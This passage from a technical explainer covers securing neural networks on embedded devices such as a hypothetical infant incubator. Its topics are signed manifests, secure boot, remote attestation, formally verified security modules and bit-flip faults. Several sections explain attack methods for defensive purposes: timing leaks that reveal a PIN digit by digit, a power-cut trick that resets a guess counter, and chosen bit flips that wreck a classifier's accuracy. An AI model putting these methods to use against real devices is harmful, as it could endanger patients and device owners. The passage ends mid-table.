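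OpenTitan uses these secrets to create signing keys. Each stage's key signs a certificate for the next stage's key, starting from a key that the manufacturer endorsed. OpenTitan issues a new certificate only when the measured software or configuration has changed. If the incubator's maker includes the network's hash in the last stage, a different network produces a different signing key.

### A manifest for the incubator

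The maker can list everything the proof depends on in a signed manifest. The table gives an invented one.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Device | Incubator controller, hardware revision C |
| Release | 7 |
| Security version | 3 |
| Weights | Hash of the weight file |
| Quantisation parameters | Hash of the scales, zero points and rescaling factors |
| Inference code | Hash of the compiled program |
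| Proof | Hash of a record containing the specification, the verifier's name and version, its result, and the hashes of the files it analysed |

The function a network computes depends on its stored weights, the quantization step, and the rounding rule in the inference code. For example, a stored weight of 109 represents about 0.85 if the step is 1/128 and about 1.70 if it is 1/64.

One signature can cover all the entries. In Caliptra's format, a table lists each file's hash, a short header contains the table's hash, and the maker signs only the header. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2024) defines a general manifest for updates to small connected devices. The manifest can describe data as well as code. The IESG, which approves standards for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), has approved a later version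 as a Proposed Standard.

Suppose an attacker changes one bit of one weight, turning 109 into 45. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, with weights in steps of 1/128, this lowers the output at (1, 0) from 0.04 to −0.46. The change also alters about half the bits in the hash of the weight file, so the file no longer matches the manifest and the boot code rejects it. If the attacker updates the hash in the table, the table no longer matches the header. If the attacker updates the header too, the signature is no longer valid. A new signature made with the attacker's own key also fails, because the fuses contain the hash of the maker's keys.

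An update replaces the whole manifest. Suppose the maker retrains the network with data from smaller babies, verifies it again and signs release 8. The incubator writes the new files to a second memory slot while release 7 keeps running, then checks them at the next start. It should raise its security counter only after release 8 has started successfully, because otherwise a faulty update could leave it with no release it accepts.

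The incubator can only confirm that the maker signed this combination of files. It cannot repeat the verification, so the link to the proof depends on the maker's build server. The server should sign only if the hashes in the proof record match those in the manifest. If the verifier analysed a model file instead of the compiled program, the record contains the model file's hash, and the maker needs the kind of evidence described in the previous section to connect that file to the compiled program.

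Suppose someone reinstalls release 6. Its hashes are correct and its signature is valid, but after its release, engineers found the counterexample from the first section, in which the network requests 35% heater power for a baby at 38.4 °C. Only the security counter stops release 6 from running, because that release has security version 2 and the fuses require at least 3. If the maker had not raised the minimum, the incubator would start the dangerous network without an error.

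Makers don't raise the number with every release, since hospitals sometimes need to return to an earlier version when an update causes trouble. *Reference ROM Specification*, from CHIPS Alliance, describes a separate counter for a manifest covering the rest of the chip's software. With a similar counter for the network, the incubator's maker could withdraw an old network without withdrawing the firmware that ran it. Caliptra has a fuse that turns off the version check, so a buyer should ask whether the maker has burned it.

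### A remote attestation exchange

The hospital's server can query an incubator to find out which network it has loaded. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* calls the device the attester, its report the evidence, and the party that assesses the report the verifier. Here the verifier is a server, not a program that proves properties of networks. A relying party then uses the verifier's result. One example in the document is a healthcare system that sends patient records only to computers known to be in a good state.

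The exchange has four steps.

1. The server sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The incubator's attestation service combines the nonce with the measurements from boot and signs both with the device's key.
3. The server checks the signature, the certificates that lead back to the manufacturer, and the nonce. An attacker who recorded yesterday's report cannot reuse it, because it contains yesterday's nonce.
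4. The server compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the maker published for each approved release.

If the report lists release 6, the server can alert the staff. The server needs the reference values for release 8 before the first incubator installs that release, or it will raise a false alarm.

*Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, by Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, specifies a report format for devices that follow Arm's security architecture. Arm's *Initial Attestation report* lists a measurement, a version and a signer ID among the fields for each software component. The report also includes a random number that the device generates each time it starts, so the server can tell whether an incubator has restarted between two reports.

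A maker could list the weights as a separate component. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes standard fields for the integrity of model parameters and the origin of training data. It is an individual proposal from a Huawei engineer and is aimed at AI agents, so an incubator maker can't assume that hospital servers will be able to process those fields.

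### Where the root of trust sits

| Form | Arrangement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| TPM or secure element | A separate chip holds the keys | A maker can add it to an existing circuit board, but its wires to the processor are exposed |
| On-chip HSM, common in car controllers | A small processor with its own memory sits beside the main cores | Keys stay inside the chip, but the maker depends on what the chip's manufacturer provides |
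| TrustZone-M | One processor switches between a Secure World and a Normal World | It needs no second processor, but the two worlds share processing time |
| OpenTitan | Open-source security chip design | Outsiders can inspect the hardware design and the boot code |
| Caliptra | Open-source block for use inside a larger chip | The same advantage, but its specification is for data-centre hardware |

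CHIPS Alliance (2025) argues that a reasonably skilled attacker can defeat a separate chip's checks by inserting a small circuit between it and the flash memory, but that a root of trust inside the main chip is much harder to bypass. This matters for an incubator that stands in a ward for years. A later section covers physical attacks on the chip itself.

Open designs make outside review easier. The security company NCC Group (2023) examined Caliptra's ROM and firmware, and the developers fixed all the problems it found. Such a review cannot show that no mistakes remain, so researchers also try to prove these modules correct.

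With a secure element or an automotive HSM, the network usually runs on the main processor, so the security hardware confirms what the device loaded but does not control the individual calculations. TrustZone-M allows a closer connection because Secure World code controls which memory the Normal World can use.

### Time and memory on a microcontroller

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) uses TrustZone-M to produce a signed proof of execution. Unlike an attestation report, the proof also confirms that a particular function ran to the end and produced a particular output.

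VECODI keeps the network in Normal World memory because the image classifier takes up 76 KB and the board has only 64 KB of secure working memory. Running the network in the Secure World would also require putting the inference library there, where a bug in it could expose the device's keys. Secure World code checks the network against stored hashes and blocks access to it. For each calculation, this code turns off interrupts so that nothing else can run, unblocks the memory, starts the network, blocks the memory again and signs the result.

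This design needs 1,523 lines of trusted code, compared with 34,865 for the version that runs entirely in the Secure World. Kiri and colleagues measured the following average times on a Cortex-M33 processor at about 110 MHz.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Check a new authorisation from the model's owner | 457 ms |
| Check, decrypt and protect the network | 77 ms |
| Run the network, without signing the result | 1,162 ms |
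| Sign the result | 230 ms |
| Erase and release the network | 3 ms |

The researchers report an overhead of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%. Their comparison version also authenticates each request and signs each result, so this figure includes only the time added by isolating the network. A device that does neither today would need at least 230 milliseconds more per signed result, about a fifth of the running time. That delay would be acceptable in the incubator, since a baby's temperature changes over minutes.

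Losing interrupts is a bigger problem for machines that must react quickly. The processor can't respond to anything else while the network runs, which may take around a second on this board. An aircraft computer with 20 milliseconds to react could not use the method with a network this slow.

Protecting the network at startup takes little time, increasing from 19 milliseconds for 5 KB of encrypted data to 77 milliseconds for 39.5 KB, about the size of the MLPerf Tiny keyword spotter. The researchers encrypted only the last three layers, about half the network, and left the rest in flash. CHIPS Alliance reports that Caliptra starts and builds its chain of DICE identities in less than 200 milliseconds at 400 MHz and occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre on a modern chip.

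### Changes after the device has started

A boot check can't detect later changes. Suppose the incubator starts at 8:00 with the approved weights and copies them into working memory. At 14:00, an attacker uses a bug in the service software to overwrite one of the copied weights. At 15:00, the server sends a new nonce and still receives a valid report with the hashes of release 7.

The nonce guarantees that the signature is new, but the measurements may be hours old. The IETF's *PSA Attestation Token* (2024), an earlier draft of the published specification, describes how the bootloader measures the software and stores the results, which the attestation service reports on request.

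The incubator could rehash its weights every few minutes, but an attacker could still change them between checks. VECODI prevents such changes by blocking access to the neural network between calculations and letting nothing else run during them. In the researchers' tests, the hardware blocked attempts to read the protected weights and overwrite the protected code, and the Secure World rejected three kinds of forged or repeated request. They tried each attack once, which shows that the mechanism works but is weak evidence that it can't be bypassed. VECODI also assumes that the Secure World code has no vulnerabilities.

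If an input triggers a bug in the approved inference code, the code may still run to the end and return a wrong answer with a valid signature. Some methods therefore record the path a program takes and the data it uses. *DIALED* (2021) does this on the MSP430, a chip too small for TrustZone. Several earlier designs needed extra circuits larger than the MSP430 itself. DIALED needs about a fifth of the logic and a fiftieth of the registers of the smallest earlier design that recorded both the path and the data.

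### Messages from the sensor

The network also depends on its inputs, which often arrive over a cable or a shared bus. If the skin probe has its own small processor, it can attach a message authentication code (MAC) to each reading:

tag = MAC(k, n ‖ reading).

The probe and the incubator's HSM share the key k, and n is a counter that increases with every message. The HSM recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the tags differ or if n has not increased. An attacker on the cable can't change 38.9 °C to 36.9 °C without the key, and the counter stops the attacker from replaying an old reading. The HSM should let the main processor check tags but not create them, because otherwise malicious software on that processor could forge readings.

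A full 128-bit tag takes 16 bytes, but a classic CAN message, the usual kind in cars, carries at most 8 bytes of data, so car makers commonly send only part of the tag. A random guess at a 24-bit tag has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker would succeed after almost five hours on average, so the receiver should raise an alarm after a few wrong tags. It should also limit how long it waits for a valid message, because an attacker who cuts the cable sends no wrong tags.

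A receiver may also want to know which software produced the reading. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) describes DIAT, a method in which autonomous devices attest to the software modules that processed a piece of data, without a central server. VECODI's proof of execution covers the code that reads the sensor, so malicious software in the Normal World can't substitute an old picture for a new one. In the demonstration, though, the pictures arrive over a serial cable from a camera that does not authenticate itself. Another device connected to that cable could supply different pictures, and the signed proof would still be valid.

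Authenticating data on the cable would stop that substitution, but a probe that has slipped onto the mattress would still send a misleading reading with a valid authentication tag.

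## Proving that a security module is itself correct

The attestation report in the previous section is only as trustworthy as the module that signs it. If the incubator's HSM leaks its private key, an attacker can sign reports for a network that the maker never approved. An HSM is a small computer with its own processor and program, so it can have bugs. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) cites faults in real devices that range from memory corruption to timing leaks.

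A proof about an HSM has to show that it gives the right answers and reveals nothing else. The second part is harder, because a module can reveal a secret through the time it takes to answer. Suppose a module releases a stored secret to anyone who knows a four-digit PIN, and compares the digits using C's standard string comparison, which stops at the first mismatch. The refusal then comes slightly later if the first digit is right. Without a limit on guesses, an attacker who measures the delay can find the digits one at a time, with at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000, even though every answer the module gives is correct.

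### Two worlds that must look the same

Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022), in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, turned this requirement into a definition. Their running example is a PIN module whose specification has three variables (the PIN, the secret and the number of wrong guesses) and two operations:

- *store* saves a new secret and a new PIN, and sets the number of wrong guesses to 0.
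- *retrieve* refuses to answer after ten wrong guesses. Before that, it returns the secret and resets the count if the PIN is right, and adds 1 to the count if the PIN is wrong.

The physical module has two input wires and two output wires, each either high or low in every clock cycle. Information-preserving refinement (IPR) relates the signals on these wires to the module's operations by comparing two worlds.

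The real world contains the device and a driver, a short program that turns "retrieve with PIN 1234" into signals on the input wires and reads the answer from the output wires. An attacker who has taken over the host computer can ignore the driver and send any signals.

The ideal world contains the specification and an emulator. An honest user calls *store* and *retrieve* directly. The attacker's signals go to the emulator, which must produce the same output signals as the real device in every cycle. The emulator can call both operations, but it cannot read the PIN, the secret or the count.

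The device satisfies IPR if there is an emulator for which nobody can tell the two worlds apart:

device + driver ≈ specification + emulator.

Suppose the device rejects a PIN after 920 cycles if the first digit is right and after 900 if not. The output of *retrieve* shows only that the PIN is wrong, so the emulator cannot determine from it which delay to imitate. The emulator could find the first digit by trying other PINs, but each wrong guess would raise the specification's count of wrong guesses, and the attacker would notice that the module locked too early. No emulator can imitate this device, so the proof fails.

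If an emulator exists, the attacker could run it instead of attacking the device and would see the same signals. The signals therefore contain only what the attacker could have learned by calling the operations. This argument requires an emulator that runs in a reasonable time. With unlimited time, an emulator for a signing module could work out the private key from the public one and then imitate a device that leaks it. The researchers rule this out by reading the emulator's code, which is short.

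Each emulator contains a copy of the device's circuit, filled with dummy data. The circuit and its program are not secret, so the copy reveals no secrets. Right after the copy compares the PIN, the emulator calls *retrieve* and writes the true result into the copy's memory.

### Knox and its three devices

The Knox tool checks IPR by symbolic execution. It runs the circuit with symbols in place of unknown values, so that each wire and register holds a formula, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the formulas match. Because the program is the initial content of the circuit's read-only memory, Knox only has to prove that the processor runs this program correctly, not every program.

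The researchers verified three devices that use PicoRV32, a small open-source processor. One is a password hasher, which mixes a stored secret into each password before hashing it. Another is a token that generates the six-digit codes people enter when they log in.

| Device | Lines of hardware description | Lines of software | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
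| PIN module | 2,670 | 190 | 60 | 470 | 217 min |
| Password hasher | 3,020 | 240 | 150 | 650 | 78 min |
| Login token | 2,950 | 360 | 180 | 830 | 52 min |

Knox found faults that testing would probably have missed. In an early version of the PIN module, the processor took a few more cycles to record a wrong guess than to reset the count of wrong guesses after a right one. An attacker could send a PIN and cut the power between those two moments, so that a wrong guess went unrecorded but the right one reset the count to 0. The attacker would not see which PIN was right, but could make nine ordinary guesses, try every PIN this way to reset the count, and then make nine more. The program gave correct answers and recovered properly from power failures, so checking those two properties would not have exposed the fault.

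In the token, the division that produces the six-digit code took longer for some values than for others. In the password hasher, the hashing circuit could receive a stray command just after power-on, but only if an address line started at a particular value. The researchers' changes to the token increased the time per code from 0.73 to 0.83 milliseconds, mostly because they rewrote one step of the calculation to make it easier for Knox to analyse.

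None of the three devices can sign an attestation report, because Knox could not handle public-key cryptography. The specification of a signature is a few lines of mathematics about very large numbers, but the circuit works for millions of cycles on 32-bit pieces of those numbers, using shortcuts to speed up the arithmetic. The two resulting formulas are so different that the solver cannot show they are equal.

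### Parfait and its five levels

In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2024) bridged that gap in smaller steps. They used their framework, Parfait, to describe the signing module at five levels and prove IPR between each level and the next.

| Level | What it contains | Link to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The operations, in the proof language F* | – |
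| Low* program | The same operations on bytes, with fast arithmetic | The developer's proof, about 500 lines including the program |
| C program | The Low* program in C | The KaRaMeL translator |
| Assembly program | Instructions for the processor | The CompCert compiler |
| Circuit | Processor, memories and serial port, with all software in read-only memory | A largely automatic comparison with an extended version of Knox |

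The proofs combine because IPR is transitive. If the circuit refines the assembly program and the assembly program refines the C program, then the circuit refines the C program. The emulators form a chain in which the circuit's emulator queries the emulator for the level above, and the last emulator queries the specification. The drivers combine in the same way.

This structure allowed the researchers to reuse existing work. The cryptography comes from HACL*, a library whose code had already been proved to compute the right signatures. The proof of the CompCert compiler covers the compiled program's results but not its timing, and a compiler can introduce a timing leak. Parfait does not need a timing guarantee from the compiler. Its upper levels have no clock and treat each operation as a single step, so time appears only in the circuit. The last comparison, which covers the circuit, would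 reveal any delay that depends on the key, whether the programmer, the compiler or the processor caused it.

The multiplication instruction on Arm's Cortex-M3 takes longer for some numbers than for others, so HACL* code that is safe on another chip could leak its key through timing on the M3.

The last comparison, between the assembly program and the circuit, is the largest because one signature takes tens of millions of cycles. Parfait runs the two side by side and stops often to compare them. Whenever the solver proves that a register holds the same value in both, Parfait replaces the two formulas for that value with a single new variable. This keeps the formulas short, so the solver handles hundreds of millions of easy queries instead of one that it could not solve.

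The signing module has 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of hardware description, and its specification has 40 lines. The module runs on Ibex, the processor in OpenTitan. The specification defines one operation that installs the keys and one that signs a message, but none that returns a key. It also requires the module to report every kind of failure in the same way. To match this, the code always computes a signature and blanks it out at the end if something was wrong, so that a failure takes as long as a success.

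The figure of 40 lines slightly understates the specification's length, because it excludes the HACL* definitions of the signature algorithm and the hash function that the specification refers to. Still, anyone who wants to know what the module does can read the specification in a few minutes.

### Effort and speed

Checking the signing module on Ibex took 80 hours of computing, while checking a password hasher on the same processor took about six minutes. Moving both to PicoRV32 took a developer two hours and required ten new lines of proof, which specify for Parfait where the new processor's registers are. Checking the signing module then took 100 hours because PicoRV32 uses more cycles for the same work.

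Writing and proving the password hasher also took two hours. Parfait's developers did this work, so another team should expect to need longer. Athalye and colleagues give no time for the first module and processor, which they developed together with the framework.

The verified module produces 1.1 signatures a second at 100 MHz. Most of the delay comes from CompCert, which generates slower code than ordinary compilers. The same program compiled with GCC produces 8.1 signatures a second, and two commercial modules, the Nitrokey HSM 2 and the YubiHSM 2, produce 12.5 and 13.7 on different hardware. Taking 0.9 seconds per signature is fast enough for an incubator that answers a server every few minutes. It would be inconvenient in a device that signs every output of its neural network. VECODI does this in 0.23 seconds per output.

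### What the proof takes for granted

Anyone relying on this module still has to trust the specification, the roughly 100-line driver, and the tools. The solver Z3 could contain a bug, as could the program that converts the hardware description into formulas. KaRaMeL's correctness proof is incomplete, and both that proof and some of the arguments that connect the levels exist only on paper. Users don't have to trust GCC, which links the final program, because the last comparison examines the finished binary.

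The module in the proof also differs from OpenTitan's hardware. The researchers replaced Ibex's multiplier, changed how the processor resets, and used their own memory and serial port. The proof does not cover OpenTitan's boot code or cryptographic circuits.

A device that correctly implements a flawed specification has the same flaw. The signing module lets anything connected to its wires install new keys at any time. Malicious software on the incubator's main processor cannot read the old key but can overwrite it, and the hospital's server then rejects every report. The device still satisfies information-preserving refinement (IPR) because the specification allows the key to be overwritten.

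These proofs assume an attacker who can set the input wires and read the output wires in every cycle. They leave out radiation, power consumption and temperature, because someone who has broken into the host computer remotely can hardly measure them. A later section covers attacks by someone standing next to the incubator, who can measure them.

### Random numbers

An HSM should be able to generate its own keys, but the specifications in Knox and Parfait are deterministic and cannot describe random key generation. In Parfait's signing module, the host supplies the keys, so whoever sets up the module could keep a copy.

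A specification that allows a key to have any value is too weak, because a device that always chose 0 would satisfy it. In the master's thesis *Verifying Hardware Security Modules With True Random Number Generators*, Zhao (2024) gives both worlds the same stream of random bits, which the emulator cannot see. The worlds must be indistinguishable for every possible stream. If the specification takes the next 160 bits as its secret, the device must take the same 160 bits and cannot reuse or reveal them.

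Zhao's tool, Karatroc, extends Knox. Verifying a password hasher that generates its own 160-bit secret took 715 lines of proof, compared with 689 for the older version that received the secret from the host. Computing time fell from 65 to 51 minutes because Karatroc no longer had to check every pause the host might make while sending the secret.

Karatroc assumes a random-bit generator that can deliver one bit per cycle, and it cannot handle an operation that keeps drawing bits until it gets a suitable number. Since the proof holds for every stream of bits, it also holds for a stream of zeros. A broken generator would make the secret easy to guess without invalidating the proof, so the maker has to test the generator separately.

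### Attestation without a separate module

For microcontrollers with no room for a second processor, VRASED, which Ivan De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues published in 2019, adds a small monitoring circuit to an MSP430-type chip. A fixed program in read-only memory computes an HMAC of the device's memory with a secret key. The circuit monitors the processor's current instruction and the addresses it uses, and resets the chip if other code tries to read the key or anything interrupts the fixed program. The researchers verified the circuit's rules with a model checker, took the HMAC code from HACL*, and proved that the circuit and code together provide secure attestation.

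APEX, from 2020, adds proofs of execution. Its circuit keeps a one-bit flag, which is 1 only if a chosen function ran from start to end without interruption and neither its code nor its output has changed since. The attestation covers the flag.

Both designs assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes, whereas Parfait checks the processor as it runs the module's program. The extra circuits cost much less than a second processor, but the chip cannot respond to interrupts while it computes the HMAC. VECODI has the same problem on larger chips.

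### Processors and open roots of trust

Parfait's proof covers one program on one chip, and every new program needs another run. Other researchers try to prove a processor safe for many programs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, a 2025 paper, covers a version of Ibex with extra memory protection. But a proof that a processor computes the right results does not rule out timing leaks. The LeaVe tool has checked simple processors, including variants of Ibex, for timing leaks, but it assumes that their results are right.

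Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, prove both properties together for a processor with a pipeline, branch prediction and interrupts. They start from a leakage contract, a list of the things that may affect timing, such as memory addresses and the outcomes of branches. For a program and its public data p and any two secrets s₁ and s₂, the timing guarantee in its simplest form is

if L(p, s₁) = L(p, s₂) for all s₁ and s₂, then T(p, s₁) = T(p, s₂) for all s₁ and s₂.

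L is the sequence of addresses, branch outcomes and other items on the list, and T is what an observer sees on the wires in each clock cycle. If a programmer keeps secrets out of the listed items, the chip's timing therefore does not reveal them either. Lau and colleagues also wrote a program that checks whether code obeys this rule, proved the checker correct, and applied it to the cipher Salsa20. The result is a single theorem about the cipher running on the chip, and its readers do not have to trust the contract.

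The processor has a minimal instruction set, runs one thread and cannot change its program while running. The theorem covers timing measured in whole cycles, but not power measurements or physical access. The processor is a research design, and device makers cannot buy a chip with this proof.

These proofs cover processors and small modules. For complete roots of trust such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, much of the recent evidence comes from searching for bugs. In *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), AI agents read the code of OpenTitan, Caliptra and the related firmware project OpenPRoT, and wrote tests to demonstrate each suspected fault. Maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs.

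That number includes missing safeguards that matter only if an attacker also has another way in, such as physical access to the chip, and nobody had to demonstrate an attack on a finished device for an issue to count. The search also misses many bugs. Of 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, the agents found 17 with the stronger of two AI models tested and 10 with the other. In five runs with the weaker model, 16 of 25 issues appeared only once, so a sixth run would probably have found more, and no number of runs can show that the list is complete.

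### Why a network is harder to specify

The 34 known bugs also show the limits of short specifications. Fifteen of them involved missing permission checks, faulty authentication or signature checks, or data that could change after it was checked but before it was used. In an earlier case, Caliptra accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller was allowed to issue them. The code handled memory correctly, so a general search for memory errors would have missed the fault. To prove that no such fault remains, someone would have to specify who may issue each of more than 100 commands, and under what conditions. That specification would be far longer than 40 lines, but people who know the design could finish it.

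A neural network usually presents a different problem, as the table shows.

| Component | Specification | What can still go wrong if the proof is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Signing module | Determines the response to every command | The specification permits something harmful, or the chip leaks its key by radiation |
| Incubator network | At most 10% heater power when the skin reading is between 38 and 42 °C | The network leaves a cold baby cold |
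| Person detector | The answer stays the same when each pixel changes slightly | The detector never sees anybody |

The signing module is easier to prove correct than the person detector because mathematicians defined the signature before anyone built the chip. The verifier checks that the chip's fast implementation computes the same function as the short mathematical definition. The person detector has no complete description other than the network itself. Proving it robust is not enough, since a detector that outputs "no person" for every photograph is perfectly robust. To exclude every failure of this kind, engineers would need a definition of a person in terms of pixel values, which nobody has.

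The incubator's network has only four inputs, so its makers can add properties until they cover nearly all of its behavior. They should specify the HSM with the same care. Parfait's signing module signs any message it receives, which suits an authority that issues certificates. In an incubator, malicious software on the main processor could send it a forged report with the hashes of release 7 and get a valid signature. The specification for an attestation module should instead have an operation that signs only the nonce and the measurements recorded at boot. The measurements must reach the module by a path that the main software cannot change.

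## Memory faults, physical attacks and what security certificates cover

The bits that store a neural network's weights can change after an incubator passes its startup checks, so an hour later it may be running a different network. Radiation can flip a bit in working memory, and a worn flash cell can lose its charge. Someone with physical access to the chip can also disturb it on purpose, or measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions. Manufacturers respond to these threats by building redundancy into memory and computation, and by paying laboratories to attack the security hardware.

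### One flipped bit

Chips usually store signed integers in two's complement. In an 8-bit number, the top bit is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Flipping the top bit therefore always changes a weight by 128 steps, half of the range. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a weight of 85 becomes −43.

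The two-input network from the earlier sections,

f = ReLU(0.85·x₁ + x₂) − 0.9·ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂),

stores 0.85 as 109 when its step is 1/128. Without a fault, the output at (1, 0) is 0.044. The table shows what each possible flip in that one weight does to it, ignoring the rounding between layers.

| Value of the flipped bit | Stored weight | Real weight | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 0.844 | 0.037 |
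| 2 | 111 | 0.867 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 105 | 0.820 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 101 | 0.789 | −0.018 |
| 16 | 125 | 0.977 | 0.169 |
| 32 | 77 | 0.602 | −0.206 |
| 64 | 45 | 0.352 | −0.456 |
| −128 | −19 | −0.148 | −0.807 |

Four of the eight flips break the property f ≥ 0. Flipping the bit worth 16 is harmless here because it changes from 0 to 1 and raises the weight, but the bit worth 8 changes from 1 to 0, which lowers the weight enough to break the property. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) cites measurements on real quantised networks in which the more significant of two bits was often the less damaging.

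A floating-point weight can change far more. In an example from *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019), flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.15625 into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵. A single integer weight can't change this much, but all the weights in a quantised layer share a scale and a zero point. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fault in either one distorts the whole layer.

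If a device rescales its sums by multiplying by 403 and shifting right by 15 bits, one bit flip can turn the 15 into a 7. The device then divides by 128 instead of 32,768, so every value in the layer comes out 256 times too large unless it saturates first. Such faults are rare because the numbers shared across a layer take up little memory. In a layer with 2,048 8-bit weights, an 8-bit zero point and a 32-bit scale, about one random flip in 410 hits the zero point or the scale. Two spare copies of those 40 bits take up ten bytes.

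### Random faults and chosen ones

Researchers measure the effect of radiation by putting a chip in a particle beam. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a test at ChipIR, a neutron source in Britain, of a chip holding a small spiking network, whose neurons exchange pulses. In the beam, one of the 262,144 bits in the weight memory flipped about every 46 seconds. The network used only 4% of those bits, so about three flips an hour hit a bit it used.

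The beam is more than a billion times as intense as natural radiation. At the common sea-level reference value of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the same memory would have one flip in about 2,100 years. Across 10,000 incubators, that is about five flips a year. Neutrons are a few hundred times as common at cruising altitude, so an aircraft computer might have a flip after several years of flying. Memory chips differ widely, and these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

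An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do far more damage than random faults. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, simulated flips in ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights take up 93 million bits. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 100 random flips lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Thirteen chosen flips lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

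Rowhammer, the best-known way to flip bits from software, repeatedly accesses neighbouring rows of DRAM. Most microcontrollers keep their weights in SRAM or flash, so an attacker needs physical access. According to *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), researchers have used physical faults to cause misclassifications on 8-bit and 32-bit microcontrollers. Some faults made the processor skip an instruction, and others altered weights in transit from flash to the processor. In the second case the stored copy can remain correct, so hashing it again later would not detect the fault.

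### Flipped bits in small networks

In an early study, Hong and colleagues flipped single bits in 19 floating-point networks. On average, about half of a network's parameters contained a bit that, when flipped, reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. Quantising a digit classifier, or reducing it to one-bit weights, lowered the share of such parameters to 1–2%.

Bacellar and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks from the MLPerf Tiny suite, flipping each bit independently with probability p. Floating-point networks fell to chance accuracy at around p = 0.00001, or roughly 65 flips among the 6.5 million bits of a basic digit classifier with 256 hidden units. Integer networks tolerated considerably higher flip rates, and networks with one-bit weights remained usable up to about p = 0.001.

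They also derived a formula for the expected squared error of a weighted sum. For small p and B-bit integer weights, its main term is

p(1 − p) · (4ᴮ − 1)/3 · ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. For 8 bits the middle factor is 21,845, and the top bit alone accounts for 16,384 of it, or 75%. For 4 bits the factor is only 85, which Bacellar and colleagues take as a reason to prefer fewer bits. But the formula counts errors in steps, and a 4-bit weight that covers the same range has steps 16 times as large. Converted to the 8-bit scale, its factor is 85 · 16² = 21,760, almost the same. The formula explains why integers survive more faults than floating-point numbers, but it gives no reason to expect 4 bits to do better than 8.

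In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) tested small satellite-image classifiers, with 840 to 3,744 weights, on a physical Cortex-M3 microcontroller. They used a debugger to flip bits one after another until the classifier changed its answer for at least one test image. The first layers were the most fragile. Low-order bits caused most of the silent errors, which is surprising because high-order bits change a weight much more. Flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights usually crashed the program instead, which a device can detect. The paper does not explain why these flips caused crashes. Because a single changed answer counted as a failure, accuracy may have barely changed.

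The same study compared two ways of storing 4-bit weights. Packing two into each byte made the networks fail after fewer bit flips than giving each weight its own byte, where half the bits are padding. But unpacked weights take up twice as much memory, so radiation would hit them about twice as often, which could cancel the advantage.

### Proofs that allow for a fault

An ordinary verifier treats the inputs as unknown and the weights as fixed. BFAVerifier, built by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, also treats one parameter as unknown. In the two-input network, a single flip turns 109 into one of the eight values in the table. The tool covers the positive values with one range, from 45 to 125, and computes linear bounds that hold for the whole range, so it doesn't need a separate proof for each value. It handles the negative values the same way and splits a range if the bounds are too loose.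 After doing this for every parameter, it passes the undecided ones to a MILP solver, which can settle them exactly.

The researchers started with 55 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property they had already proved for it. The networks had been retrained because the linear bounds proved few properties of the original ones. For each combination, the researchers then allowed up to one, two or four flipped bits in any single parameter, which made 165 problems. BFAVerifier found a fault that broke the property in 133 of them (81%), proved 14 safe and ran out of time on the other 18, so the true share may be higher.

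Depending on the property, the tool proved an average of 98.0% to 99.9% of the parameters harmless. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, so a maker would have to give special protection to a few hundred at most.

For six small digit classifiers with 8-bit weights, one flipped bit could change the answer on 69 of 120 unaltered pictures. For two networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, the tool proved that no single flip could change any of 40 answers. Bacellar and colleagues, however, found that wide networks failed sooner than narrow ones. The results differ because Zhang and colleagues allow one faulty parameter however large the network is, while Bacellar and colleagues use a fixed probability per bit, which produces more flips in a larger network.

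BFAVerifier's proofs do not yet apply to a typical microcontroller, because the tool assumes that the device converts the stored integers back to floating-point numbers before calculating. They also do not cover faults in two parameters at once. An ACAS Xu network has about 84 million pairs of parameters, too many to check one by one. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that convolutional layers, which are common in image and speech networks, use each stored weight in many places, so a single fault in a weight corrupts every place that uses it. BFAVerifier can represent this, but Zhang and colleagues expect its bounds to become much looser.

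Despite these limits, such a proof would be more useful if the weights were also reloaded regularly. If the incubator copied fresh weights from flash every night, two independent flips on the same day would be extremely unlikely, and the proof would cover a single flip. The proof would not cover a particle that damages two neighbouring weights at once, or an attacker who causes several faults.

### Detecting and correcting faults

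| Defence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
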